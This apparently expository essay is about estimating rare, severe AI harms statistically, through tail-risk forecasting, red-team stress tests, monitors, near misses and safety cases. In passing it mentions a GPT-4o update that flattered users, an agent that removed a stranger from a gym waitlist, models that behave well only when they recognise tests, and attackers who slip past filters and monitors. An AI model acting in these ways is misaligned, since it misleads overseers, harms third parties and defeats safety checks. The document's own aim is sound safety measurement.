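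There are too few data to estimate *α* for the worst AI harms, but losses from cyber incidents may be a useful comparison. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that the mean loss was around 160 times the median. The 0.17% of events that cost more than $1 billion add at least $1.7 million to that mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concludes that cyber losses mostly follow distributions with an infinite mean. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, explains that the sample average then has no finite value to converge to, however much data one collects.

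Real losses can't be infinite, but the expected damage still depends on the size of the worst possible event, which can't be learned from ordinary data. If *α* is 0.8 and no loss can exceed a million times the smallest one, the mean is about 75 times the smallest loss. Raising the limit to a billion increases the mean to about 312 times the smallest loss.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use while the largest losses are growing. This evidence is weak because it comes partly from public incident databases and lawsuits, which cover only some of the harm. But if the trend is real, a company could report a falling incident rate while the expected damage rises.

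### When neither arm has an event

Suppose a trial compares an old and a new model and records 100,000 incidents in each arm, none of them the rare kind. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 100,000 incidents in either arm could still be of the rare kind, which would add 300 units to the expected harm per incident. The new model's expected harm per incident could therefore be hundreds of units higher or lower than the old model's.

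Medical analysts usually leave out trials with no events in either arm when they pool risk ratios, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, part of a widely used handbook on combining trials. Such trials don't indicate which group has the higher risk or by how much. Deeks and colleagues also warn against assuming that the larger group is safer because the upper bound on its risk is lower, since the investigators chose the group sizes. Pooling many trials can help only if some of them contain events.

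A test without failures also does little to distinguish a dangerous model from one that is half as dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that after 520 prompts without a failure, the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by only 23%. If the higher of the two rates is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds.

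### When all users share one flaw

Sample-size calculations for trials of individual users assume that harms to different users are independent, but the users may all be talking to the same model, and one flaw in it could harm many of them. Suppose a product with a billion users faces two hypothetical dangers. The first gives each user an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmed each year, so about 1,000 are. The second is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that criminals discover a flaw in the model and use it to harm a million users at once. Both dangers have an expected 1,000 victims a year, but there is a 99.9% chance that a year of data will include no victims of the second.

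In the second case, the correlation between two users' outcomes is about 0.001. A billion users then provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, by the design effect. Randomising more users to the same two models doesn't help, because the trial still contains only two models.

A shared fault can spread within days, as it did when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Insurers worry about shared faults too. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon says the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses.

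Researchers call the use of one algorithm everywhere a monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the standard concern that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the danger. Their main example is hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who is rejected but not how many. This argument doesn't apply to safety, because the number of people harmed isn't fixed. But they also suggest that faults may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm, and a company that finds a flaw in a shared model can fix it for everyone at once.

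Using models from several companies would reduce the danger only if those models fail in different ways, and the extent of that difference is hard to determine. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement between models depends on how much agreement researchers would expect from independent models.

### When attackers adapt

Scammers and hackers look for ways around a safeguard, so its effect may fade. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of attacks at launch and its effect halves every three months. A two-week trial would find that it blocks about 76% of attacks on average, but over the first year it would block only 27%. A small trial can be especially misleading, because attackers have little reason to work around a filter that covers 1% of accounts. Once the filter covers everyone, one attacker who finds a way around it can share the method with others.

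Determined attackers can also keep trying. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave only the answer that its standard settings favoured most, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

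Some of these harmful answers may be labelling errors. A grader that wrongly flags an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. Still, a model's failure rate per answer is a poor guide to its safety against someone who needs only one harmful answer.

### When common harms fall and rare ones rise

An intervention can reduce the number of incidents and still increase the expected damage. Suppose a company replaces its human reviewers, who make many different mistakes, with an automated monitor. The monitor halves the number of ordinary incidents but misses the same attacks everywhere it is used, which makes rare, severe incidents 10% more common.

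| | Ordinary incidents | Expected rare incidents | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 11.0 million |
| Automated monitor | 500,000 | 1.1 | 11.5 million |

A trial would correctly show that incidents fell by half, and the company would probably keep the monitor. But an increase of more than 5% in the rare kind would cancel the benefit. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting even the 10% increase would take about 1,650 rare incidents in the arm with human reviewers, so nobody could run such a trial or would want to.

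### Forecasting rare behaviour from its largest probabilities

Researchers have tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in tests. Even the deployment simulation that OpenAI runs can't reliably detect behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go further by using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. A test that draws one answer per request shows only whether the model failed. They instead estimate each request's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model responds to it with the undesired behaviour. The method has four steps:

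1. Estimate *p* for a few hundred test requests.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the score that one in *n* requests should exceed, where *n* is the number of requests expected after release, and convert it back to a probability.

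For example, suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests. Its base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third for each tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of the undesired behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of these tests, that behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler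 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the new method's average error was a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. In other tests, which used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error was about 5 percentage points.

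These results show that tests can give early warning of behaviour that has not yet appeared. But the forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as later ones and that the line stays straight beyond the data. The first assumption fails when attackers adapt, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The second cannot be checked at the scale that matters most. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousandfold increase in requests, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The method also predicts only the model's behaviour and not the damage that follows. If errors are as large as in the first test, comparing the forecasts for two models could not show that an intervention had halved the risk.

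Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have needed by drawing answers from the original model. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe version. An answer 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) devote more of their sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, so they don't need to create an unsafe version.

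Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance after another model reworded the request. A test set that lacks the dangerous wording can therefore badly underestimate the risk. They report accurate predictions of the worst case among unseen requests, but they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%, so they extrapolated only to a set about twice as large. Versions of the same request probably also appeared in both sets, which makes prediction easier. Their method requires access to the model's weights, and they did not test it on reasoning models or long conversations.

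These forecasts cover only behaviours that someone has thought to define. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) instead limit the probability that the next session contains a new type of failure. They build on I. J. Good's 1953 estimator, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 types of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new type is about 0.12%.

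Li and colleagues' upper limit on the chance of a new failure remains valid even if developers check it repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it is low enough. However, the test tasks must resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. The limit also treats all new failures alike, so a 0.12% chance of a new failure could be a chance of a misplaced file or of a catastrophe.

### Treatment effects on extreme quantiles

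For losses that vary in size, researchers can compare the worst outcomes in each arm instead of the averages. A quantile treatment effect is the difference between, for example, the loss that one in 1,000 users exceeds with an intervention and the loss that one in 1,000 exceeds without it. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, extend this to quantiles beyond the largest observed value. They estimate how heavy each arm's tail is and extrapolate from there. In its simplest form:

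loss exceeded by 1 in 1,000,000 = loss exceeded by 1 in 1,000 × 1,000^*ξ*

Here *ξ* is 1/*α*, so a larger *ξ* means a heavier tail. Suppose a company tests a fraud warning on 100,000 users per arm:

| | Loss exceeded by 1 in 1,000 users | *ξ* | Extrapolated loss exceeded by 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | $10,000 | 0.5 | $316,000 |
| With the warning | $8,000 | 0.7 | about $1 million |

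The warning reduces fairly large losses but seems to increase the largest ones, which an average could easily hide. These estimates are rough because only about 100 users in each arm lose more than the one-in-1,000 amount. The 95% interval for *ξ* without the warning runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, so the extrapolated loss could be anywhere from $158,000 to $631,000.

The method also assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the observed data. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) presents an estimator that is no longer distorted by adding a constant to every outcome, but it still has to extrapolate. The assumption is reasonable if the largest frauds are bigger versions of ordinary ones, but it fails if they have a different cause, such as an agent that gains access to a bank's systems. Data on fraud also cannot show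 how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon.

### Near misses and precursors

Nuclear regulators can't wait for reactor accidents to learn whether plants are becoming safer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore studies precursors, events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. It set up its programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). The programme's main purpose was to assess the risk from all American plants together rather than from each one.

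According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts rank events by the probability that they would have led to reactor core damage. Reyes, in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, gives the threshold for a precursor as one in a million. Most events fall short of that threshold. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024 and that analysts dismissed 141 of them in a first screening. An older NRC report counted 138 precursors in ten years. The last precursor it rated as significant, meaning a probability of at least one in 1,000, was from 2002.

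Aviation also collects reports of near misses, and AI companies could do the same. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries for lessons on near-miss reports and when reporting should be mandatory.

Suppose a dangerous request must get past three safeguards to cause a catastrophe: the model's refusal, a filter, and a monitor that blocks suspicious accounts. A near miss is a request that gets past the first two but not the third. If there are 50 near misses a year and the monitor fails one time in 1,000, we should expect one catastrophe every 20 years. A trial of an intervention that halves near misses needs about 47 of them in the control arm, according to the earlier formula. It would take roughly a year to observe that many near misses and more than 900 years to observe 47 catastrophes.

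The weak point is the monitor's failure rate. People who get past two safeguards may be unusually skilled, and the monitor might miss one in 100 of them instead of one in 1,000, which would mean a catastrophe every two years. The intervention could also stop only the less skilled half of the attackers, which would halve near misses but hardly change the danger. Near misses are a surrogate endpoint and can fail Prentice's condition. Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates by testing pumps and generators separately, but AI safeguards change with each release, and several built on the same model may fail together.

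The number of near misses also depends on who reports them. Eastern Eye (2026) describes an observatory that has recorded more than 1,600 incidents this year in which AI systems escaped their users' control. In one, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to give its own user the place. The observatory relies on posts on X, mostly by software developers, and says it probably misses many cases. Its count could rise because agents behave worse, because more people use them or because more users post about them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, whose crash counts don't measure risk without data on how far the cars drove.

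### Stress tests and safety cases

A stress test creates conditions in which a safeguard might fail, so it can rank two models even when neither has failed in normal use. If attacks succeed 5% of the time against the old model and 2% against the new one, about 590 attempts on each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that a stress test that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if the testers are more likely to break unsafe models than safe ones. In an illustrative case, a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall ninefold. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also break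 90% of safe models, failing to break a model would provide no evidence about whether it is safe.

Nobody knows these percentages for catastrophic misuse, because there is no collection of models known to be safe or unsafe in this sense. Stress tests also assume that testers attack as real attackers would and that the model behaves as it would in normal use. If a model recognises tests and behaves well during all of them, more tests add little evidence that it is safe. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but, as Jones and colleagues point out, the failure may be too rare to ever occur in practice.

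A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. For example, a company might argue that its model refuses dangerous requests, that its filter catches most of what gets through, and that it can shut down an attack in time. The company has to state what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove, so others can find the gaps.

A safety case relies on untestable assumptions about how its pieces of evidence fit together. Suppose passing each of three tests reduces the odds that a model is unsafe tenfold. If the tests are independent, passing all three reduces the odds a thousandfold. If they all depend on the same grader, which misses the same failures every time, the true reduction may be close to tenfold. A safety case also assumes that its list of dangers is complete, and neither a trial nor a near miss can reveal a danger that has never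 produced any sign.

### Measuring near misses or relying on judgement

One response to these problems is to confine causal measurement to common harms. A randomised trial protects an estimate for fraud or loneliness against confounding, but every step in extrapolating from that estimate to catastrophes depends on assumptions the trial didn't test. A precise estimate for common harms can also give false confidence about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* similarly argues that, for sufficiently rare harms, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

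The drawback is that decisions about the largest harms would then rest mostly on expert judgement, and experts get almost no feedback on events that never happen. Near-miss counts can show that an expert is wrong, for example if they expected five a year and 50 occurred. Judgement can also be right when the measurements are wrong. Some testers were uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it anyway. That single case is remembered because the testers were right, so it doesn't show how often such unease is a false alarm.

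Near misses are therefore better evidence than judgement alone, as long as investigators count them the same way in both arms. There is more reason for caution about converting them into a number of catastrophes prevented, because that number depends on how often the last safeguard fails. In the example with three safeguards, a company could report that its intervention reduced near misses from 50 to 25 a year, and that the remaining risk is one catastrophe every 40 years if the monitor misses one attacker in 1,000, or one every four years if it misses one in 100.
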